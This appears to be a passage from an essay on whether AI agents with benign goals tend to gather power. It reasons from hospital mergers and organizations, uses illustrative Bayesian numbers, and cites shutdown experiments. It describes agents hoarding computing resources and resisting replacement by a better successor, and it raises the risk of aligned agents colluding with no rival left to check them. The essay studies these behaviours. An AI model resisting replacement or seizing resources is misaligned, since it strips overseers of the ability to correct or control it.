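The wording of a goal may matter more than whether it is benign. In the hospital model, two hospitals that counted only their own patients raised their price far more after merging than two equally caring hospitals that counted everyone in town. AI agents with differently worded goals might differ in the same way, but this is an inference from the model and has no experimental support.

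Suppose two AI agents are looking for new drugs and have 100 hours of computing to share. One finds a drug for every ten hours it uses, and the other finds one for every five. If the slower agent wants to find as many drugs as it can, it should try to get all 100 hours, which would produce 10 drugs. If it wants as many drugs as possible to be found, no matter which agent finds them, it should leave all the hours to the faster agent, which would find 20. Both goals are benign, and a developer could easily write one while meaning the other.

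The same difference would affect how an agent responds to being replaced. An agent that counts everyone's discoveries should welcome a better successor, but one that counts only its own has a reason to resist, much as Omohundro's robot resists anything that stops it from playing chess. In one of the shutdown experiments, models stopped resisting when researchers said that a more capable system would replace them. We would expect this from an agent that wanted the work done regardless of who did it, but the models may just have understood their instructions better.

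Having an agent count everyone's results, not just its own, is only a partial safeguard. An agent that wrongly believed it was the best researcher would still try to get all the computing power. In the hospital model, the two hospitals that counted the whole town's patients also gained by merging. Agents that share a goal about the whole world have good reason to work together. That is good if the goal is right, but dangerous if it is slightly wrong, because no rival is left to resist them.

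Developers usually score an AI system on its own work, so training might give it goals about its own results in particular. This is a guess, because a system's goals don't necessarily match what earned it rewards.

### How far to change one's mind

Suppose that somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that agents with benign goals usually gather power as a means to those goals. We can call this the convergence claim. How much should the organizations change their mind? By Bayes' rule, it depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The probabilities below are made up, but they give an idea of the size of the effect:

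| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the organizations gathered money | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Nonprofit hospitals spent spare cash on care in a crisis | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Some organizations kept power at their missions' expense | 40% | 80% | 33% |

The first row rests on the most cases, but it raises the probability of the claim only from 50% to 60%, because managers' interests, the law and luck would have produced much the same pattern. Without those rival explanations, the chance of seeing the pattern if the claim were false might be only 10%, and the probability of the claim would rise to 90%. If we treat the three rows as independent, together they raise the probability from 50% to about 55%.

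The evidence from organizations tells us about AI only to the extent that AI agents behave like organizations. Suppose that AI agents with benign goals have a 70% chance of gathering power if the convergence claim is true of organizations, and a 40% chance if it is false. The evidence from organizations then raises the overall chance from 55% to about 56%. Assuming that AI follows organizations much more closely, with chances of 90% and 20%, raises it only from 55% to 58%.

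Some people will choose different numbers and could reasonably move several times further from their starting estimates. But the evidence depends on two uncertain steps, and each weakens it. Experiments on AI agents avoid the second step. In the office experiment, agents took a permitted shortcut far more often when it helped with the job, which is better evidence of how current AI agents treat useful means than any hospital merger could be. But those agents were doing short jobs with little to gain, so the experiment provides almost no evidence of what an agent would do if it had decades and billions of dollars.
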